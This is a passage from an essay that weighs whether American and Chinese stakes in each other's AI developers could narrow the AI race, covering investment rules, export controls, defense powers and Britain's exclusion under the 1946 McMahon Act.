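| A few shares bought on an exchange | Usually legal in the United States, but China limits money going abroad | Usually legal, though China may review purchases that affect its security |
| A minority stake in a private developer | Open to American review if it brings influence or technical access | Illegal or subject to notice in the United States, with a wider ban proposed; may need Beijing's approval |
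| Control | Almost certain to fail | Almost certain to fail |

The rules therefore allow small, passive holdings but block nearly everything that would give either country real influence over the other's AI. Small holdings do little to narrow the gap. If Chinese investors bought a total of 2% of Alder, and Americans owned none of Birch, the gap for the Chinese side would fall only from V to 0.98V.

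Both governments could loosen these rules, but they have been tightening them. They worry that investment helps a rival build AI, while Bostrom hopes it will make the rival less eager to build its own. Purchases of existing shares come closest to satisfying both the governments and Bostrom, because the company gets no new money. A deal letting each country's wealth fund buy, say, 10% of the other's leading developers from existing shareholders would be a more realistic first step than open investment in everything. At Anthropic's value of $1.5 trillion, a 10% stake in that company alone would cost China $150 billion. China would have to believe that Washington would honor its stake, after watching what happened to ByteDance and to Russia's reserves.

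### What the dividends would not buy

Even if Birch's government received its $200 billion from Alder every year, it would still need the American government's permission to buy Alder's best AI. The June export controls on two of Anthropic's models suggest that the American government might refuse. Bostrom expects that it might even keep the most capable systems from its own citizens.

Birch's government could ask for a contract that entitled it to use the AI on the same terms as American customers, but an export ban would override the contract. A copy of the AI on Birch's territory would be a much firmer guarantee, but it would also give a rival the military technology that the export controls are meant to withhold.

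Owning shares gives even less protection against Alder's AI being used in war. The United States already has extensive power over its defense contractors, most of which are companies whose shares anyone can buy. Under the Defense Production Act, it can make a company accept government orders and fill them first. A foreigner who owns shares in Lockheed Martin earns money when the company sells a fighter jet but has no say in how the jet is used. If Alder designed weapons or ran cyberattacks for the American military, Birch's government would be in the same position, and it would receive higher dividends as the threat to Birch grew.

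Britain once had a much stronger claim to an American technology than any shareholder would have. It helped develop the atomic bomb, and in 1943 and 1944 Roosevelt and Churchill agreed in writing to cooperate fully on atomic energy and to continue after the war unless both sides agreed to stop. In 1946, after the bomb had worked, Congress cut Britain off with the McMahon Act. Britain was a close ally with little reason to fear an American attack, but it still spent heavily to repeat the work and tested its own bomb in 1952.
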